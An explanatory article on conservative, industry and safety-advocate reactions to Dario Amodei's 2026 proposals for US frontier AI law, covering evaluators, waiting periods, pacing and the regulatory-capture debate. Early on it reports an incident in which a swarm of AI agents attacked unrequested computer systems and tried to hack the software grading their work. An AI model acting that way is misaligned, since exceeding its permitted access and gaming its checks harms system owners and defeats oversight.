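# Conservative and industry skepticism toward Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals for AI legislation

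## What Amodei proposed in November 2026

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 30 November 2026 he published an essay outlining a US law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. The law would require those companies to assess and test their models, let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and wait before using a new model to help build its successor. The government could stop them from releasing a model, or from training it at all. Conservative writers, an adviser to President Donald Trump and parts of the technology industry objected. Some said the plan would entrench large companies, others said it would give government a power it cannot use well, and others said it would serve Anthropic's own business. Much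 of the dispute is about what the proposals contain and what they leave undefined.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers build the technology and how well societies govern it. With the right choices, he argues, the risk can become very small. The case for legislation rests on this premise, because if safety is largely a matter of care, a law can require care from everyone.

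### From disclosure to pacing

Anthropic had asked for regulation well before November. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Anthropic supported state laws that make companies publish their safety practices. By June 2026 it wanted stricter rules, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called transparency "no longer sufficient" and set out a framework for federal law. As The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarised the framework, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and the authorities could block risky models.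 Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates research and development.

None of this was meant to slow the technology. As late as January 2026, Amodei thought a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for his change of mind, which is why Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, treats the essay as a turning point. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI, Anthropic's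 main rival, and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

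His remedy was pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Companies would keep training models but would take enough time to align them (to make their behaviour match what their developers intend) and to build safeguards, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The plan had three steps:

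1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the way the company trains them.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support.
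3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its competitors. When Amodei restated the plan in November, he named China as the country to negotiate with and said the United States should keep its export controls in place in the meantime.

The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the leading AI companies promised to police themselves. They signed it on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *AI leaders beg* that eleven weeks after the September essay there were still no new laws and "no real enforcement".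 The administration has since added deadlines to the accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

Even supporters of pacing struggled to say what it required. In mid-November, the policy writer Anton Leicht complained that nobody knew what it meant or how to implement it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) warned that until this changed, opponents would accuse supporters of wanting things they did not want, and supporters would promise benefits that would never arrive. The November essay appeared twelve days later and gave a partial answer.

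### The five principles

Amodei calls the text "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation". It lists five principles, with reasons, and he presents them as the minimum an effective law should contain. It leaves open much of what a statute would have to settle.

The first principle extends risk assessment to an earlier stage. Anthropic had long favoured compulsory assessments for models that companies sell. Under the new proposal, a company would have to complete one each time it starts training a new frontier model and each time it starts using one internally, according to the essay as quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The assessment would cover alignment, the company's ability to monitor the model, and security. Technology commentator Michael Parekh explains in two newsletter posts on the essay that an unreleased model can go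 wrong or be stolen as easily as one on sale. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly, but would give sensitive details only to independent evaluators or regulators, according to the second post, Parekh (2026), *AI*. The company would write the assessment itself, and this principle alone would not give anyone the power to stop a company from proceeding.

That power comes with testing and auditing. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would run compulsory tests on frontier models. According to Parekh, the tests would cover biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. If a model presents "an unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its commercial release, its use inside the company, or its training. Lifland also quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions should follow a well-defined administrative process,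 so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret judgements.

Regulators of medicines and aircraft have long had the power to keep products off the market. This provision is unusual because it would also let officials stop a model from being trained at all, a decision they would have to make before anyone could test the finished model. The quoted passage does not specify how much risk is unacceptable. The October draft bill, which Anthropic had circulated to congressional offices some weeks earlier, was more exact. It allowed blocking only where a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power but still expects contested judgement calls, because the science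 of risk assessment is too immature to prevent them.

Amodei proposed a legal requirement for embedded evaluators, the opening step in the September essay. Every frontier company would have to give outside assessors roughly the same access as its own employees. The assessors would judge whether the company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate and verify that they work as the company describes. The proposal follows bank supervision, in which the regulator's examiners work in the bank's own offices. Unlike tests of a model, embedded evaluation would examine how the company operates, such as whether staff follow the procedures, whether the monitoring runs, and whether anyone reads the alerts. In the passage that Lifland quotes, the evaluators assess and verify, while any decision to block remains with the government. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay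 for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic already hosts evaluators from METR, SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture.

The speed limit is the newest idea in the essay. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end are routine jobs that AI models have done inside AI companies for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervening or understanding the process. Journalists usually define RSI by this end point. For example, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes it as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei calls the end point "full RSI". He says that AI cannot yet do it but may be able to soon, and he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to try. A law therefore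 has to draw a line between filtering data and full automation.

Amodei proposes a waiting period. A company that has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would not be allowed to use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. With a 60-day wait, if a company finished such a model on 1 March, its researchers could not use it to develop a stronger successor until 30 April. They could still use older models for that research, and the waiting period itself would not prevent the company from selling the new one. If each model built the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four, however short training became. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it shapes another. Anthropic has voluntarily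 adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the earlier of the two newsletter posts, notes that work on safety and security is exempt from it.

Lifland ran the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days through the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The median result was a delay of about two months in the arrival of AI that fully automates AI research, and of three and a half to five months in the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The calculation also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely trigger the wait, depending on how the agency read "significantly". On these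 figures, the wait would slow AI progress modestly, although critics describe the plan as a halt to American AI.

The last principle, pacing the frontier, is the broadest. Amodei had raised two methods in September. The government could cap the computing power that companies spend on research into stronger AI, or it could set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of any model that reaches one "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". He remains open to both, but is more "enthusiastic" about the thresholds, Johnson reported, because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that improves its safeguards sooner may proceed sooner under a threshold, while a cap slows companies regardless of how careful they are. For example, if the agency set a threshold at the ability to carry out a major cyberattack unaided, a developer would have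 to show matching protections before training or deploying a model with that ability.

Johnson writes that Amodei suggested having the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence set the thresholds and judge the protections. Congress would have to give it that authority by statute. This part of the outline would require the most of government, because the agency would need to measure capability and safety and have a rule for how much safety justifies a given level of capability. Lifland prefers the cap on computing power for now. Parekh observes that a cap would directly reduce demand for AI chips, while thresholds would not do so directly, a difference that matters to chipmakers such as Nvidia and to their investors.

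The thresholds and the power to block training overlap, and Parekh calls the combination "something close to a license to train" because an agency could prevent a company from training a frontier model that the agency judged too capable for its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Amodei does not appear to use the word "license" for this. The term seems to describe the effect fairly, though Amodei's outline would let a company start training unless the government objects, whereas a true licensing system would require permission first.

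### Which companies and models the rules would cover

By Parekh's summary, the framework applies only to companies "at or near the frontier". Neither Parekh's account of all five provisions nor the provisions Lifland quotes set a numerical threshold for that phrase, whether in computing power, revenue, research spending or test scores. The October draft bill, by contrast, classed a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic), according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

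With a fixed numerical threshold, a company knows in advance whether the law applies to it, but as the technology advances, a threshold that covered three or four firms in one year may cover dozens a few years later. The standard "at or near the frontier" adjusts with the technology, but a young company cannot tell from the phrase how close to the frontier it must be for the law to apply, and has to trust whoever will interpret it.

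The outline is also ambiguous about which companies and models it covers. The duty to admit evaluators falls on "all frontier AI companies", while the duty to assess risks applies to each "new frontier model". Frontier companies also make small, cheap models, and a firm that trains nothing large may download a powerful model and adapt it to its own business. On a natural reading, the outline covers neither the small models nor the adapting firm, since neither involves a new frontier model, but a bill would need definitions to make that clear. Whether the rules would reach start-ups and makers of custom models is the main factual question behind the charge that they favour large companies.

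### No general pause, and no reliance on promises

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not do so. Some of the sharpest disagreement on this point comes from people who think his outline is too weak. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Lifland thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

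Amodei also considers voluntary restraint insufficient. Anthropic has taken several of the steps on its own, including a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next generation of models, which *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported. He hopes that other companies will follow one company's good practice, but he writes, in a sentence that VandeHei and Allen quote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The argument is strongest for the speed limit, because a company that waits 90 days while its competitors do not loses 90 days in a field where, by Amodei's own estimate, the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It is weaker for risk assessments, which a company can carry out alone with much less harm to its competitive position.

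Two further positions limit what the industry would get in return. The first is on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Many technology companies want a single national rule, and Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. This is somewhat firmer than Anthropic's position in June, when it accepted preemption only if the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework, and only for the specific safety functions that law covered.

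The other position concerns liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that companies should remain liable in court for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that complying with an AI law should not shield them. A company could pass every test and satisfy its evaluators but still lose a lawsuit. Amodei also backs three bills intended to restrain China's AI development, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. These are separate from the five principles and from the frontier safety bills now before Congress.

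### Congress in early December

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. They agree with Amodei on these points.

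The bills differ in how far they go. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is closest to Amodei's November essay. It would place evaluators inside AI companies, though they would be government employees rather than the independent outsiders Amodei describes. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, much longer than a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and longer than the year covered by Amodei's September warning about what AI agents might be able to do.

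Democrats won the House and the Senate in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Johnson describes a campaign in which voters turned against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence on policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive legislation, Parekh writes, and some senators want a special committee on AI. Any bill they pass will still need President Trump's signature.

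## Who objected and who agreed

The conservative magazine National Review summed up the response to Amodei's proposals as "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published on 1 December. The description fits conservatives close to the White House, but it fits the other leading AI companies less well. Executives at three of those companies called for limits or regulation that same week, although VandeHei and Allen, who collected their statements, do not report that any of them endorsed Amodei's outline. Other critics thought the outline was too weak.

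Terry writes that Amodei has again asked the government to impose "his own proposed regulations" on every frontier company and has "touted" the measures Anthropic already adopted voluntarily. Terry names no critics in the opening paragraphs, and the rest of the item is behind a paywall. Terry was writing only a day after the November essay appeared and treated it as a repeat of earlier appeals, so the "chilly reception" may partly refer to the response to those appeals.

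### Critics of the November essay

The critic closest to President Trump is David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council and used to advise the administration on AI. On 30 November he called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the firms it governs instead of the public, arguing that large companies could afford to comply and start-ups could not. Part of his criticism concerned Anthropic's earlier draft bill, from October. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he objected to its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

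Some suspicion came from outside conservative circles. On 2 December, Taegan Goddard, who runs the political news site Political Wire, quoted VandeHei and Allen's column in *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026). He added one sentence, suggesting that Anthropic and OpenAI might simply want regulation to protect their market position and keep out new competitors. He did not discuss any of Amodei's five principles.

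Sacks is the only opponent VandeHei and Allen quote. They cite no start-up founders or free-market policy institutes, the groups that might be expected to object most to new costs for small firms. Opposition in the first days after the essay is therefore easier to document among the president's allies than across the technology industry.

Academics who commented were more receptive. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, interviewed Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, for Newsweek on the day the essay appeared. Cohen wanted AI expertise that AI companies do not own, and expected companies to behave differently if they had to disclose errors. Both ideas resemble Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and incident reports.

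### What rival companies said in the same week

The essay came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, and leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their own statements within hours. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, came closest to Amodei's position. They write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies must continue to build smarter AI but should limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

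This resembles the capability thresholds in Amodei's fifth principle, but Amodei would leave the thresholds to a federal agency, while Altman and Brockman, according to Constantin, want the companies to agree on them.

Their reasons also differ. Amodei bases his case on careful development, whereas Altman and Brockman warn, in a passage VandeHei and Allen quote, that even "perfectly aligned AI" could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, a developer that succeeded at alignment could still have a reason to stop at a given level of capability.

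Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a different initiative, from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans should always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Hassabis reposted Burnham's statement. He wrote that human oversight and adaptable safety standards were essential as AI development accelerates, and that he looked forward to working with governments, according to *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

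Burnham's statement overlaps considerably with Amodei's first two principles. According to 凤凰网's summary, Burnham wants developers to disclose the risks they find, independent experts to test the most powerful models, and people to be able to step in when AI goes wrong. The summary mentions no waiting period between models and no government power to block training. Hassabis could therefore support everything in it and still oppose those two parts of Amodei's outline, which would slow a company down the most.

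Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told Axios in the same week that "there is no path forward without regulation." He did not specify which regulation in the remark VandeHei and Allen quote. But in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, a podcast interview of 17 September, Patel had described Suleyman as believing that the threats are real and that Anthropic is making things worse.

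### How the September essay had been received

Rival executives had responded to Amodei more directly in September, when Altman agreed within hours of the first essay and Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed its direction. They were supporting a general call to slow down, since Amodei had not yet said what a law should contain. By November he was asking for specific legal duties, and the executives' reported statements about his plan had become vaguer. VandeHei and Allen report no new statement from Musk.

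Other technology leaders had objected within two days of the September essay. Huang and Isaac (2026), in *Alguns no Vale do Silício estão questionando apelos por uma desaceleração*, a New York Times article in Portuguese translation, reported that these leaders argued "sensationalising" the risks of AI served to hamper competition. A week later, Gao (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief says regulation is not a bad thing*, described Silicon Valley as splitting into two camps over AI safety. Suleyman did not fit neatly into either, because he criticised Anthropic but also argued that companies should not build things they cannot control.

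The September critics mostly questioned the companies' motives. Sacks's later argument about compliance costs does not depend on motives, because a rule can burden small firms whatever its author intended. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had already separated motive from effect. He argued in *Frontier Overhangs* (2026) that pacing might be sincere, but that the extra time would also be strategically useful to the frontier companies. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece published on 18 September by the conservative site The Patriot Post, was harsher. It accused the companies of wanting an antitrust exemption so that they could form a cartel.

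Writers who favoured regulation also objected, because they did not want the industry to design it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself and to trusting Amodei with so much power over the outcome.

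In the November essay, Amodei partly answers these writers. He now says no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution", since a single company that defects could put the public at risk. Under his outline, officials rather than companies would decide whether to block a model. Critics such as Karpf could still object that the head of a leading AI company drafted the outline.

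The table below sorts the main reactions by group and by essay.

| Group | Reaction to the September essay | Reaction in the days after the November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | The Patriot Post, 18 September: the companies want to form a cartel | David Sacks, 30 November: the plan is regulatory capture; Terry, 1 December: the reception is "chilly" |
| Sceptics in technology and the press | Executives quoted by Huang and Isaac, 14 September: alarm hampers competition; Thompson, 21 September: pacing would be useful to frontier companies | Political Wire, 2 December: the companies may want to block competitors |
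| Rival AI companies | Altman, Hassabis and Musk, from 12 September: support for a slower pace | Altman and Brockman, 30 November: limit superintelligence; Hassabis, 30 November: keep humans in control; Suleyman, same week: regulation is necessary |
| Critics who want stronger public control or a slower pace | Noah, 16 September, and Karpf, 17 September: regulate, but do not leave it to the companies | Lifland, 1 December: a step in the right direction, but too weak |

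### Washington's impatience with AI executives

The agreement among company leaders in September did not persuade Washington to act. On 15 September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that their warnings were running into political intransigence. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, published the same day, Olson (2026) offered the explanation that most people agree the industry needs oversight, but few trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

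By late October, lawmakers and White House advisers were telling Axios that AI leaders had become a serious political liability, as Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*. Even officials who favour AI wanted its leaders to stop talking and build their products safely. Officials complained that executives promised prosperity and warned of doom, sometimes in the same public appearance.

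Members of both parties were annoyed, for different reasons. Republican Senator John Curtis said the industry was out of touch with ordinary Americans and failing to explain the value of its products. Another Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, wrote to Amodei in October to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary". Democratic Representative Ro Khanna said the public could not trust billionaires to make decisions about its safety, and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political spending. Moreno's complaint suggests resistance to Amodei's case for regulation, while Khanna's is compatible with a strict law as long as the companies do not write it.

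Administration officials distrusted Anthropic partly because Amodei had attended a gathering with Trump in late September without disclosing safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews. The October draft bill added to the distrust, partly because a senior Anthropic policy official retracted some of it.

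All of this happened before the November essay, so it does not show what officials thought of the five principles, but it helps explain why a detailed proposal from Amodei might meet resistance regardless of its contents. OpenAI also met resistance when Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, called its policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

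The experts Stanton interviewed in November disagreed about whether Republicans would now cooperate. Cohen expects the administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto, which takes a two-thirds majority in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may be willing to work with Democrats on AI safety.

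### The complaint that the plan is too weak

The AI Futures Project raised the opposite objection to the November essay. Writing for the group on 1 December, Lifland supported compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators without reservation and welcomed the waiting period, a far warmer response to the individual provisions than Sacks's. Lifland's "serious disagreements" were about how much time developers need and whether the United States can gain that time by itself.

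Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even if AI speeds up the research, and therefore calls for a pause and an international agreement. If talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

Because the November essay discusses international coordination so little, Lifland infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough. Amodei does not say so outright, and in a footnote he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. To protect the American lead, he would back up the export controls with stronger security for the models.

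Lifland also estimated how much delay Anthropic's voluntary measures would cause. If companies observed a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because it affects pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, while other research continues. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low.

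Some employees of the leading companies also want to go further than Amodei. VandeHei and Allen cite a report from late November, shortly before the essay, that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their employers can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of them want the companies to stop training new ones, which Amodei's outline would not require.

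## The charge of regulatory capture

When David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", he was referring to the rules' cost to start-ups. The term also implies an accusation about motive, which economists have long distinguished from a rule's effects.

### Capture in economic theory

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the idea of regulatory capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can do things for a firm that it cannot do for itself, such as fixing prices or keeping out new competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not admitted a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The public puts up with this because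 each passenger loses only a little from expensive tickets and has no reason to study route licences, while each airline has a great deal at stake and lobbies accordingly.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its rivals more, they have to raise prices or produce less, and the firm can then charge more. A firm that keeps selling the same quantity comes out ahead if the price increase multiplied by that quantity exceeds the increase in its total cost. A fixed compliance cost, which is about the same for a small firm as for a large one, works mainly by discouraging new companies from entering the market, though it can also push small ones out. It does not change what a rival must charge for one more unit.

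Bruce Yandle, then an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that groups with different motives can support the same regulation. His example was the laws in parts of the United States that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists made the public case for the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from a day without legal competition. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting safety advocates as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies who stood to gain from regulation as the bootleggers. Anthropic is hard to place in either group because it could belong to both.

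### Benefit, motive and public harm

The charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic combines three claims, none of which implies another: that the rules would benefit the company, that the company seeks them for that reason, and that they would be bad for the public.

A company can sincerely support a rule that benefits it, as Ben Thompson acknowledged in September. It can also lobby for an advantage and miscalculate. For example, Anthropic could win a law with capability thresholds and then become the first company whose model an agency blocks.

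A rule can even be designed to benefit its sponsor and still be good policy. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It came to support international limits on them while developing substitutes to sell. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 suited DuPont's business and also protected the ozone layer. A badly designed rule can also harm the public without helping anyone in the industry. Amodei accepts this, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulation can reduce a technology's benefits and that AI laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 would have risked "pointless or low-value compliance requirements".

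Each claim needs its own evidence. Showing that Anthropic would benefit requires knowing what the rules cost each company. Whether the public would lose depends on how serious the risks are and how far the rules reduce them. Motive is the hardest to establish. Amodei writes in the November essay that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. Motive probably matters least for a legislator, because a law has the same effects whatever its sponsor wanted.

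### How the accusation developed

By May 2025, Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, was accusing Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. His best-known version of the charge came that October, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on AI that argued for both optimism and "appropriate fear". Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The word "strategy" implied intent, and Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

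Clark answered that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation, including its preference for a federal standard. In a longer statement on 21 October 2025, Amodei pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense for the company.

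Both of Amodei's points are only partly true. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers above the revenue threshold, but a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The argument about customers holds for start-ups that build products on Claude, but those that train their own models, or adapt ones that are free to download, may take business from Anthropic. Sacks's complaints in 2026 were largely about such companies.

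In July 2026, Sacks defended open-weight models on the *All-In* podcast. Developers of such models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks was answering critics who wanted to label Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. He said American companies could legally build on these models using their own computers, without sending data to China. He named the start-up Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which had both taken the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. Stigmatising such models, he said, would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". The dispute was over intellectual property, but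 his answer shows that he believes Anthropic fears competition from American companies that build on open models.

In August he used the phrase "DMV for AI". The DMV, or department of motor vehicles, is the state office that licenses drivers, and Americans associate it with queues and paperwork. The comparison suggests delay, which can hurt a young company more than a fee does. A start-up with twelve months of cash uses up a quarter of it during a three-month wait for approval, while an established company can keep selling its older models.

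After the September essay, Sacks said he wanted product liability, the prospect of lawsuits over harmful products, to discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In a Bloomberg interview relayed by 凤凰网, he called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. He objected to Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption that would let rival companies discuss a coordinated slowdown. He said that making a safe product was a basic obligation and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it.

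In the same interview, Sacks said he would accept some narrow regulation. He thought standards for transparency and auditing were a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. Anthropic (2026) had proposed something similar three months earlier in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which recommended that evaluators certify their independence and disclose their funding and any shares they hold. It also suggested that a common industry fund could pay evaluators, and that the government could assign highly rated ones to companies at random so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient. These safeguards matter for the theory of capture because an auditor who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to go easy on it.

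The complaint about bargaining fits the November essay less well. A company that wanted regulation to shield it would be expected to ask for protection from lawsuits in return for compliance, but Amodei rejects such protection. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, his only remaining disagreement with Sacks on this point is over whether liability is "enough alone to ensure safety".

Anthropic's October draft bill drew the charge again. According to 24/7 Wall St., Sacks wrote on 17 October that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that as written it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Here he objected to the bill's scope, which legislators could address by changing the definitions.

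Supporters of strict regulation also accused Anthropic of self-interest over the same draft, but they objected that it was too weak rather than too strict. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and seemed to put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. Both accusations can be true, since a rule could be strict enough to deter a start-up but too weak to restrain a large company. But because critics can cite either a strict rule or a lax one as evidence of capture, calling a rule "capture" explains little unless they also show who would pay under it.

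### The fixed-cost argument

In his reply to the November essay, as VandeHei and Allen quote it, Sacks called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He said they would not work for "the long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise", meaning the many specialised models that businesses build or adapt for their own use.

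To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that obeying the law costs every covered company $20 million a year, whatever its size. The last column adds an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million, the threshold in SB 53.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |
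| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Without an exemption, the rule could destroy the smallest company but would barely affect the largest. If the rule cost each company $2 million instead of $20 million, it would take a tenth as much of each company's revenue, but the smallest company's share would still be a thousand times the largest's. The largest company could also easily meet Salop and Scheffman's condition. If weaker competition let a company with $50 billion in revenue raise prices by 0.04% without losing customers, it would recover its $20 million.

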